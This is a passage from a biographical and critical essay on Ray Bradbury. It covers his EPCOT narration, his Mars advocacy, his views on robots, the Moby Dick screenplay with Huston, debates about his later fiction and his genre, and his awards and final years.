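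The 1982 narration is a shortened and tidied version of Bradbury's speech that keeps some of his words. In 1977 Universal Man asks "Where did we come from and where go?", speaks of "the Dust from which we are formed" and invites the audience to find themselves in the past. The 1982 narration, as MousePlanet quotes it, begins "Where have we come from? Where are we going?" and then mentions "the dust from which we were formed" and a journey into the past "to know ourselves".

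Bradbury supplied the ride's premise and much of the opening speech, but probably not most of what riders saw. Walt Disney Productions' *The Spaceship Earth Story* (1982), a company newsletter from the month before the opening, credits him with "a preliminary storyline". Designers took it to Fred Williams, a dean at the University of Southern California, who helped them draw up a timeline of communications, from which they developed the ride's 17 scenes. A preview from August 1982 in the DIX Project archive credits Bradbury with the introduction, which is about right.

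Bradbury thought of Spaceship Earth as his building. Brian Sibley, a British writer and broadcaster, rode it with him on 22 October 1982. Sibley (2010) remembers Bradbury talking over the narration to explain why he had chosen each moment in history. He also remembers the newsman Walter Cronkite as the narrator, but Cronkite did not record his version until 1986. For that version, which replaced Bradbury's text after about four years, the designer Tom Fitzgerald rewrote the narration at a fifth-grade level because riders could not follow the "poetic" original while looking at the scenes.

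He later gave the company ideas for its park near Paris without asking for payment. The museum says many of them went into the design. Nichols can find only one idea for the Orbitron, a ride in which rockets circle among planets. Bradbury suggested turning the planets in the opposite direction to the rockets to make the rockets seem faster, and some of the planets do turn that way.

### Mars, on stage and on the ground

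Bradbury supported spaceflight through writing and speaking. His essays for *Life* magazine on the Gemini and Apollo missions reached millions of readers, according to *Ray's Predictions* on his official website. In the 1960s he often spoke at Caltech and at the nearby Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the NASA centre that runs many planetary missions.

Scientists liked Bradbury more as a speaker than as a collaborator. He wrote a planetarium show for the Smithsonian's Air and Space Museum in which the sun gave birth to the planets. The astronomers who checked it took his metaphors literally and told him they were wrong. He eventually sold the show in California.

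On 12 November 1971, the day before Mariner 9 became the first spacecraft to orbit another planet, the Caltech scientist Bruce Murray held a public discussion of Mars. Caltech Library's *Mars and the Mind of Man* lists the panel as Murray, Bradbury, Arthur C. Clarke, the astronomer Carl Sagan and Walter Sullivan of *The New York Times*, who moderated. In a transcript of his remarks, Bradbury (1971) says he would "much rather listen to our scientific friends", then reads a poem about people who stretch to touch the sky and finally grow tall enough by rocket. He also joked that he hoped the spacecraft would find Martians with signs reading "BRADBURY WAS RIGHT", a line that Kirkus Reviews' *Mars and the Mind of Man* (1973) quotes from the book of the event.

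The July 1976 discussion was also a NASA event, held while Viking 1 was orbiting Mars and mission managers were looking for a safer landing site. Bradbury's website says he witnessed the Viking landings that summer. Time opened its report on the first landing, on 20 July, with a passage about settlers from *The Martian Chronicles*. By then, reporters and NASA officials associated him with such events.

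A disc carrying *The Martian Chronicles* reached Mars in 2008 on the Phoenix lander (Bell, 2012). Bradbury died on 5 June 2012, and two months later the Curiosity rover landed in Gale crater. On 22 August, which would have been his 92nd birthday, NASA (2012) announced that the mission's scientists had named the landing site Bradbury Landing. The rover made its first drive the same day and ended up about 20 feet from where it had landed.

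### His case for settling space

Bradbury made his fullest argument for spaceflight at the 1976 discussion. He said people go into space because they love life and are terrified of death, and because the urge is in their genes. He also took from George Bernard Shaw the idea that the universe is matter slowly turning itself into imagination and will. Humans are part of that process, he said, and it may end with them if they stay on Earth. That night he read a poem about his first visit to the rocket assembly building at Cape Canaveral, in which the choice is to sink "back to dust and tomb" or to go on to Mars and save mankind.

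Bradbury was least reliable on the cost of spaceflight. Tired of people asking why the country spent so much on space, he said that in the biggest year it had spent $500 million, about half of one per cent of the military budget. NASA's budget had reached nearly $6 billion a year in the mid-1960s. He was right that the military spent far more, but his figure for space was about a twelfth of the actual peak.

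The novelist James Michener objected from the same stage. He described an old man in a Portuguese epic who watches Vasco da Gama's ships leave and predicts that they will bring no good to the lands they find. In *The Martian Chronicles*, Americans bring chicken pox to Mars and then remake the planet in their own image, which comes close to what the old man predicted.

Bradbury gave his rule for such meetings in a speech from one of his plays, which he also read in 1976. A robot priest tells a starship's crew that they will meet "your own flesh, terrifying and strange", and must "Treat it well." That is a good answer to the settlers' vandalism in *The Martian Chronicles*, but kindness would not have stopped the chicken pox, which nobody in the book meant to spread.

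The book also complicates the idea of Mars as a refuge. Most of its settlers go home to the war, and the family in the last chapter escapes only by giving up its old way of life. In his speeches, Bradbury kept that chapter's hope but mostly left out the need to give up the old way of life. His article about testifying to the National Commission on Space, published in The Planetary Report's *Viking* (1986), is titled "There Is Life on Mars, and It Is Us!" The title repeats the chapter's closing image, the reflections in the canal, but leaves out the ruin of Earth.

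If Mars is lifeless, settlers cannot repeat the worst event in *The Martian Chronicles*, in which a human disease kills most of the Martians. But Bradbury said in 1976 that even the smallest bacillus on Mars would be "one more part of ourselves". By that standard, it would matter a great deal if settlers' germs harmed Martian microbes, and he did not say what he would do about that risk.

Nichols sees a real change in Bradbury's outlook between the early 1950s and these speeches. He thinks Bradbury always had both moods, though, and that magazines bought the warnings while audiences after Apollo wanted a visionary. That sounds right, and it is a reason not to treat the speeches as Bradbury's considered judgment of the earlier book.

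### Robots as history teachers

Bradbury's first long statement about robots was "The Machine-Tooled Happyland", which *Holiday* magazine published in October 1965. It was partly a late reply to Halevy. Bradbury (1965) wrote that the gamblers of Las Vegas had become robots, while Disneyland's robots were "people, loving, caring and eternally good". He thought machines had no morals of their own, but that the way people designed them could "lure us to be better or worse".

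He then imagined a museum in the year 2065 where robots act out history. Caesar dies in the Senate, King John signs Magna Carta and Hitler shouts at Nuremberg. People repeat the past, he argued, because they only half believe in it. Robots could perform in the same room as the audience, like actors in a play, but with the perfection that is possible in film and rare on stage. Students who had stood in the re-created crowd at Nuremberg might finally believe it had happened.

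Bradbury admitted that this frightened him. He said such museums had to be run by people who would "lie only through occasional error", but the only safeguard he offered was his trust in Walt Disney, who died about a year later. The blog Afflictor objects that the machines would make an uncertain past uniform. This is a serious problem because it follows from the feature Bradbury liked best, exact repetition. If a mechanical Caesar dies the same perfect death ten thousand times, audiences learn one interpretation as though it were the event.

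### The 1974 letter

In 1974 Sibley, then 25, wrote Bradbury a fan letter in which he asked about Disney and worried about Disney's robots. Bradbury's reply is his best-known statement on robots. GeekMom's *Ray Bradbury: More Afraid of People Than Robots* quotes it at length.

Bradbury asks Sibley why, if he is afraid of robots, he isn't afraid of books. People have feared books throughout history, Bradbury says, but books are only extensions of people, and so are machines: "Any machine, any robot, is the sum total of the ways we use it." His example is the film projector, which he considers a robot even though it doesn't look human. He argues that although the projector is inhuman, it repeats truths that people put into it and, more often than not, makes its audience more human.

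Bradbury then tells Sibley that rejecting all robots because some might do harm would be like burning all books because some are dreadful, mashing all cars because some drivers have accidents, or burning down the theatres because some films are trash. He thinks it would be better to make good robots, such as teachers for subjects that bore everyone, or a Plato who sits in Greek class and answers questions about his *Republic*.

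Bradbury writes, "I am not afraid of robots. I am afraid of people, people, people." He lists Catholics and Protestants, whites and blacks, and English and Irish killing each other, and promises to teach against it using robots, saying his voice "will speak out of them."

The argument works well against banning robots, but cars are an odd example for a man who never drove. Nichols says that Bradbury had seen accidents and found cars frightening. In 1976 Bradbury complained that cities were "locked into the automobile", a problem that one person's careful driving could do little to change.

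Sibley had asked about robots taking over the human world, and that worry has a stronger form than the one Bradbury answered. A robot teacher takes the place of a person, unlike a book, which does nothing until someone reads it, or a projector, which shows every audience the same film. A robot Plato who answers any question a student asks must also produce sentences that nobody wrote for him, so it is no longer clear that he only repeats what people put in. Even if no one intends harm, people could come to depend on such machines because they are pleasant and patient, and find out what they have lost when nobody is left to do the job. Bradbury knew this danger, since it happens to the parents in "The Veldt".

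Fifty years later, Sibley (2024), in *LETERS FROM THE MARTIAN CHRONICLER*, wrote that he and Bradbury had already been debating "what we would now refer to as 'AI'", with Bradbury for it and himself anxiously against. The Plato who answers questions is AI in the modern sense, but Disney's figures of 1974 performed a fixed show and had more in common with a projector. The comparison with books fits Plato less well than it fits anything else in the letter.

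### Whether he was consistent

Bradbury's later remarks on technology seem inconsistent. In 1982 he wrote that people asked him to predict the future when he wanted only to prevent it or, better yet, build it. Admirers usually leave out the part about building it, which makes him sound gloomier than he was that year, when EPCOT opened. In a 1985 interview he praised computers. In 2010, when he was nearly ninety, he complained that there were too many machines, and he told Weller that electronic books were not books because a computer has no smell and cannot be held like a book.

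Bradbury plainly did not object to machines as such. The 1974 letter suggests that he objected only to bad uses of them, and two of his best-known inventions fit that view. The automated house in "There Will Come Soft Rains" has no part in the family's death. The Mechanical Hound of *Fahrenheit 451* fits even better, because Montag makes nearly the same point about it twenty-one years before the letter. He remarks that people have put only hunting, finding and killing into the Hound, and thinks it a shame if that is all it can ever know.

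The nursery in "The Veldt" does not fit as neatly. Nichols reads the story as one about bad parenting, and the parents are certainly at fault. But they use the nursery for the purpose it was sold for, and it pleases the children so well that they stop needing anyone else. This is closer to the 1965 essay, in which machines "lure us" by their design. In "The Murderer" (1953), a character fed up with his wrist radio asks what makes such conveniences "so temptingly convenient".

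Bradbury's remarks about television are the hardest to reconcile with his letter to Sibley, where he wrote that a machine is the sum of its uses. Two years later he told the Caltech audience that television "diminishes everything it touches", whatever it shows, because viewers despise anything smaller than themselves. He thought bigger screens would help to sell the space age. In *Fahrenheit 451*, though, the screens already cover the walls and Mildred still wants another one.

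His views are more consistent if the 1965 essay is taken as the guide and the 1974 letter as advocacy, written to cheer up a nervous young fan. On that interpretation, people are responsible for what they build, but a machine's design also influences how its users behave, and Bradbury disliked machines that drew people away from each other and from books. This covers the nursery, the parlour walls, the electronic books and the complaint of 2010, which was about the number of machines, not their misuse. He feared losing reading most, but it cannot have been his only test, because the house reads its owner a poem, and the nursery's victims lose their children, not their library. The interpretation also raises a doubt about his favourite robot, since he did not tell Sibley why a student who could question Plato in class would still go home and open the *Republic*.

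## From the Moby Dick screenplay to the Pulitzer citation

Bradbury finished *Fahrenheit 451* in mid-August 1953. On 19 August, the film director John Huston offered him the job of writing the screenplay for *Moby Dick*, which kept him busy until the following spring. Weller's *Moby Dick Photo Essay* reproduces the page of Bradbury's day planner for the day of the offer.

### How Huston came to hire him

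Bradbury had wanted to work for Huston for years. He had seen *The Maltese Falcon* fifteen times. He told Weller that he waited until he had three books to show before asking his agent to arrange a meeting, on Valentine's night in 1951. When Huston offered him the *Moby Dick* screenplay, Bradbury said he had "never been able to read the damn thing". He went home, opened the novel in the middle and found Ahab's speech about mowers asleep in the hay under the Andes. He decided he could do the job because he loved Shakespeare and heard Shakespeare's language all through Melville.

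Huston chose him because of "The Fog Horn", a story in which a sea monster hears a lighthouse's horn and rises from the deep to answer it. Huston wrote in his 1980 autobiography that he "saw something of Melville's elusive quality" in the story, as quoted in Travel Between the Pages' *When Ray Bradbury channeled Herman Melvile* (2024). Bradbury learned this only in October 1953, according to a passage from Eller's biography in First Things.

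Bradbury's earlier film work had gone badly. He had written a 119-page treatment for *It Came from Outer Space* (1953) that was close to the finished film, but another writer, Harry Essex, got the screenplay credit. Decades later, Bradbury said Essex had "retyped" much of it, according to The Pulitzer Prizes' *Spotlight*.

Bradbury was terrified of flying, so he travelled to Europe by train and ocean liner with his wife, two small daughters and a governess. From September 1953 to March 1954 he lived and wrote in a Dublin hotel near Huston's house, then moved to London to finish the screenplay.

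### Cutting Melville and moving Ahab

Bradbury asked Huston whether he should study the Freudian and Jungian interpretations of the white whale. Huston said no, because he was hiring Bradbury and wanted any faults in the script to be Bradbury's own. The opening, which Bradbury wrote on the ship, survived. The rest was hard, because Melville keeps interrupting the story with essays, asides and stage directions. Bradbury moved material from late in the novel to the front.

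In *Call Me Ishmael* (Eller, 2016), an excerpt from his second volume on Bradbury, Eller counts more than thirty outlines and 1,500 pages of text for the *Moby Dick* screenplay, which ran to 150 pages in its final form, though Bradbury told Weller in 2010 that he never wrote outlines.

Bradbury's biggest cut was Fedallah, Ahab's mysterious Parsee harpooner. He thought Fedallah "a terrible bore" and feared that one mystical symbol too many would make the audience laugh. At the end of Melville's novel, the whale drags Fedallah under and resurfaces with his body tied to its side by the harpoon lines. Ahab dies separately, when a line catches him round the neck and pulls him out of his boat. With Fedallah gone, Bradbury gave his death to Ahab, who goes down with the whale and comes back up lashed to its side. The sea moves Ahab's arm, the crew think he is beckoning, and they follow him to their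 deaths.

Bradbury was justifiably proud of this. One change repaired the damage done by the other and gave the crew a motive for their last attack. Many people now think Melville wrote the scene. Eller points out that Arthur C. Clarke, in his novel *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), compared a dead astronaut's waving arm to Ahab's gesture.

Bradbury wrote the ending in London in one day, and he told the story for the rest of his life. He looked in the mirror, announced that he was Herman Melville, typed for eight hours and ran across London to give Huston the pages. His biographers disagree about the date. Weller, in an essay that Slightly Intrepid's *Moby Dick takes Ray Bradbury to the brink* (2024) quotes, gives 14 April 1954 and 37 pages. Eller gives Sunday 2 April and 36 pages, but 2 April was a Friday. He also says that Bradbury finished his last revisions by 14 April. Bradbury remembered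 the day as a Sunday, and the 14th was a Wednesday, so Weller's date probably belongs to the final revisions. Bradbury more likely wrote the ending on Sunday 4 or 11 April.

### The quarrel and the credit

A few weeks earlier, Bradbury and Huston had nearly come to blows. At a dinner in Huston's London club, Huston mocked Bradbury's friends, his fear of flying and his habit of saying "God bless you" to waiters, until Bradbury swore at him. Outside, Huston threatened to throw a punch and Bradbury offered to take it. An elderly woman told them there was no need to fight over a cab. Eller, who tells the story, warns that everyone present told it slightly differently. Huston still needed the revisions, and he agreed to make peace in the morning.

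They parted on good terms in April. Bradbury offered to share the screen credit, in return for what Huston had taught him about shaping a script, and Huston declined. But the film's credits in 1956 named both men as writers. Bradbury protested to the screenwriters' guild, which ruled in his favour and then reversed its decision on appeal. Phil Nichols, in Bradburymedia's *Bradbury vs. Welles* (2009), says nobody had produced new evidence.

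Nichols finds the case for Bradbury convincing because Bradbury's own version of the script, published half a century later, already contains the major changes to Melville's structure. That seems right about the structure, but a script cannot show what Huston contributed in months of conversation. Bradbury's offer suggests that in 1954 he thought Huston's contribution had some value.

At least one famous scene was neither man's work. Orson Welles, who plays the preacher Father Mapple, claimed to have written his own sermon. Nichols compared it with the sermon in Welles's stage play *Moby Dick—Rehearsed* and found that the two use almost the same lines from Melville, beginning and ending at the same points. The sermon in Bradbury's published script is quite different.

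Bradbury's longest account of these months is a novel, *Green Shadows, White Whale* (1992). It is a fix-up of short plays and stories about Ireland that he had written over the years, linked by fictionalised memories of Huston. The Los Angeles Times (1992) called it "charming, delicate". Huston had died five years earlier and could not give his side. The novel shows how Bradbury wanted to remember him, but it is poor evidence of what either man said.

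### Whether film and fame cost him his fiction

The success of *Moby Dick* brought Bradbury many offers to adapt other people's novels, and he turned them down. Weller writes that the offers arrived while Bradbury was still in Europe in 1954 and includes *Anatomy of a Murder* among them, but that novel did not come out until 1958. Bradbury also refused to adapt *War and Peace* because he could not get through the book. He said the usual fee for it was $100,000.

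Bradbury was much more willing to adapt his own work. Eller argues across two volumes that these adaptations, together with lecturing and consulting, "bled off his once broad channel of original short story production" (quoted in McGiveron, *Review of Bradbury Beyond Apollo*). Bradbury typed as much as ever, but from the late 1950s he spent more and more of his time turning old stories into plays and scripts, then rewriting those. Eller thinks Bradbury wrote almost all the stories people now remember in the first twenty years of a seventy-year career.

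*Dandelion Wine* (1957), about a boy's summer in Green Town in 1928, only partly supports this argument. Bradbury had been struggling with a long novel about Illinois, and Eller told Middletown Public Library's readers that Bradbury took five years to give up on the novel as a whole. At the suggestion of Walter Bradbury, his editor at Doubleday, he pulled out about eighteen stories and wrote bridges between them. The rest of the novel appeared as *Farewell Summer* in 2006. Although *Dandelion Wine* came out after *Moby Dick*, Bradbury had written much of it earlier, and some of the material, including "The Night", went back to the mid-1940s. Eller describes the trouble as writer's block, so Bradbury's work in Hollywood doesn't fully explain the delay.

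*Something Wicked This Way Comes* (1962) is better evidence against Eller, because the novel grew out of a film that Bradbury had tried and failed to make with Gene Kelly. Its central idea came from a 1948 story, "The Black Ferris". A carnival arrives in Green Town with a carousel that can make its riders older or younger, and two boys and the father of one of them have to defeat its owner. Bradbury wrote 150,000 words and cut 50,000 of them, and Eller says he was prouder of this novel than of any of his other books.

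Between 1962 and 1985, Bradbury published only one novel, *The Halloween Tree* (1972), which his publisher sold as a children's book. He started his own theatre company in 1964 and also did his Disney and NASA work during this period. He kept publishing collections, but critics liked them less.

Bradbury published more novels while writing for *The Ray Bradbury Theater*, a cable television series that ran from 1985 to 1992, than in the twenty years before it. During the run he published *Green Shadows, White Whale* and two detective novels, *Death Is a Lonely Business* (1985) and *A Graveyard for Lunatics* (1990), which The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction rates as his strongest work for many years. He also adapted his own stories for all 65 episodes, some of which Eller concedes "lacked distinction". Without the novels, the series would look like the perfect example of what Eller describes.

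Some of Bradbury's adaptations did more than copy the original. In his stage version of *Fahrenheit 451*, Clarisse survives and Captain Beatty finds some redemption through his relationship with Montag. Other projects are harder to defend. *Leviathan '99*, which retells *Moby-Dick* in space with a white comet in place of the whale, began as a radio play, became a stage play and an opera, and appeared as a novella in 2007.

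Eller's argument accounts better for the drop in the number of Bradbury's stories than for the weakness of the later ones. In *Ray Bradbury at 100* (Weller and Gioia, 2020), Dana Gioia, a poet and critic who became Bradbury's friend, dates the best work to 1950–1959 and wonders whether Bradbury's kindness gradually softened the anger and anxiety behind his early fiction. Weller agrees. This is only a guess about character, but it fits the usual complaint that the later stories are sentimental. The distraction of writing television scripts might explain careless writing, but it doesn't obviously explain sentimentality.

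### Whether he wrote science fiction

Gioia credits Bradbury with changing the position of science fiction in American literature. He says the field had other good writers, but Bradbury was the first to reach the general public and to attract many women readers. He also notes that the biggest Hollywood hits up to 1950 included no science fiction and only one fantasy, *The Wizard of Oz*, while nearly all of today's belong to one genre or the other. He has no doubt that Bradbury was the most influential writer in that change. The lists show that taste changed, but not how much Bradbury contributed. Filmmakers' own statements are better evidence, and The New Atlantis names Steven Spielberg, James Cameron and David Lynch among those who cite him.

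Some fellow writers were less grateful. L. Sprague de Camp complained that Bradbury had become an "anti-science fiction writer" who owed too much to Ernest Hemingway and William Saroyan. The editor Anthony Boucher was friendlier. According to Eller, he thought Bradbury had done the most to bring science fiction into the mainstream but had never really written any.

A critic in *The New Atlantis* finds Bradbury careless about plausibility. In *Fahrenheit 451*, Faber invents a tiny radio that lets him guide Montag in secret. The firemen find it, and nobody mentions it again, though most science fiction writers would have made more of such a device. The same critic considers only a small proportion of Bradbury's work first-rate. *The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction* says many readers find his plays and poems stilted and oversentimental, and that critics attacked *I Sing the Body Electric* (1969)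 for softness more than any of his other collections. It classes him as a fantasist in an older, pastoral tradition whose contribution to science fiction was small but very influential.

Bradbury often agreed that he was a fantasist. He liked to say that he had written only one science fiction book, *Fahrenheit 451*, because science fiction deals with the possible and fantasy with the impossible. By that definition, *The Martian Chronicles* is fantasy. But when Weller asked him for *The Paris Review* why he wrote science fiction, he accepted the label and defined the genre much more broadly, as "any idea that occurs in the head and doesn't exist yet, but soon will". His example was a story about a pill that brings about women's liberation.

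Both statements apply the same test, since he also told Weller that science fiction is "the art of the possible, never the impossible", but they differ in how much of his work passes it. The automated house in "There Will Come Soft Rains", the nursery with screens for walls in "The Veldt" and the constantly ringing wrist radio in "The Murderer" were all possible, and engineers have since built something like each of them. All three stories are therefore science fiction by the broader definition. His claim about *Fahrenheit 451* holds only if he meant whole books, since his collections mix stories that could happen with stories that couldn't.

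### The three national honours

Science fiction and fantasy organisations had already given Bradbury their lifetime awards, in 1977 and 1989. The national honours came after he turned eighty.

In 2000 the National Book Foundation gave him its Medal for Distinguished Contribution to American Letters, a career award separate from the National Book Awards it gives to individual books. According to the Pulitzer Prizes' biography of him, the medal recognized his stature in literature and his effect on so many readers over so many years. Weller asked whether the award meant that science fiction had become respectable, and Bradbury said, "To some extent." He remembered when people at parties would call a science fiction writer Flash Gordon all evening.

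President George W. Bush presented Bradbury with the National Medal of Arts at the White House in November 2004. Dana Gioia, then chairman of the National Endowment for the Arts, the federal arts agency, had pressed for the award. No science fiction writer had received it before, and Gioia wanted to honour kinds of American creativity that the medal had ignored. The two men first spoke when Gioia telephoned with the news. Bradbury's doctors told him not to travel, but he went in a wheelchair, with three of his daughters.

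The Pulitzer board awarded Bradbury a special citation in 2007 for his "distinguished, prolific and deeply influential career", calling him "an unmatched author of science fiction and fantasy". None of his books won the annual Pulitzer Prize for fiction. William Congdon accepted the citation for him from Lee Bollinger, the president of Columbia University. Weller says Gioia also advocated for Bradbury to receive this award.

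People who call Bradbury a laureate of science fiction or of the space age are describing his reputation, since he never held an office with that title. Gioia later became California's poet laureate.

### Last years and papers

Bradbury had a stroke in 1999 while working on a story at his house in Palm Springs. It paralysed an arm and a leg, and he never recovered enough movement to type. A few days later he asked his daughter Alexandra to bring the manuscript of a detective novel, *Let's All Kill Constance* (2003), to the hospital, and dictated it to her. From then on he dictated to Alexandra over the telephone, and she typed the pages and faxed them back for him to correct with a pen. He told Weller that the change had not much altered his prose. Several of the books he published after the stroke, including *From the Dust Returned* (2001) and *Farewell Summer*, completed projects he had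 planned decades earlier.

Bradbury died in Los Angeles on 5 June 2012, aged 91. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction gives 6 June, but *The Bradbury Era* (Feeney, 2012), published six days after his death, and most other accounts give 5 June.

Bradbury left his personal library to the public library in Waukegan. His remaining papers and the contents of his office went to the Ray Bradbury Center in Indianapolis, which Eller co-founded and directed for ten years. Eller also edited *Remembrance*, a 2023 selection of Bradbury's letters.
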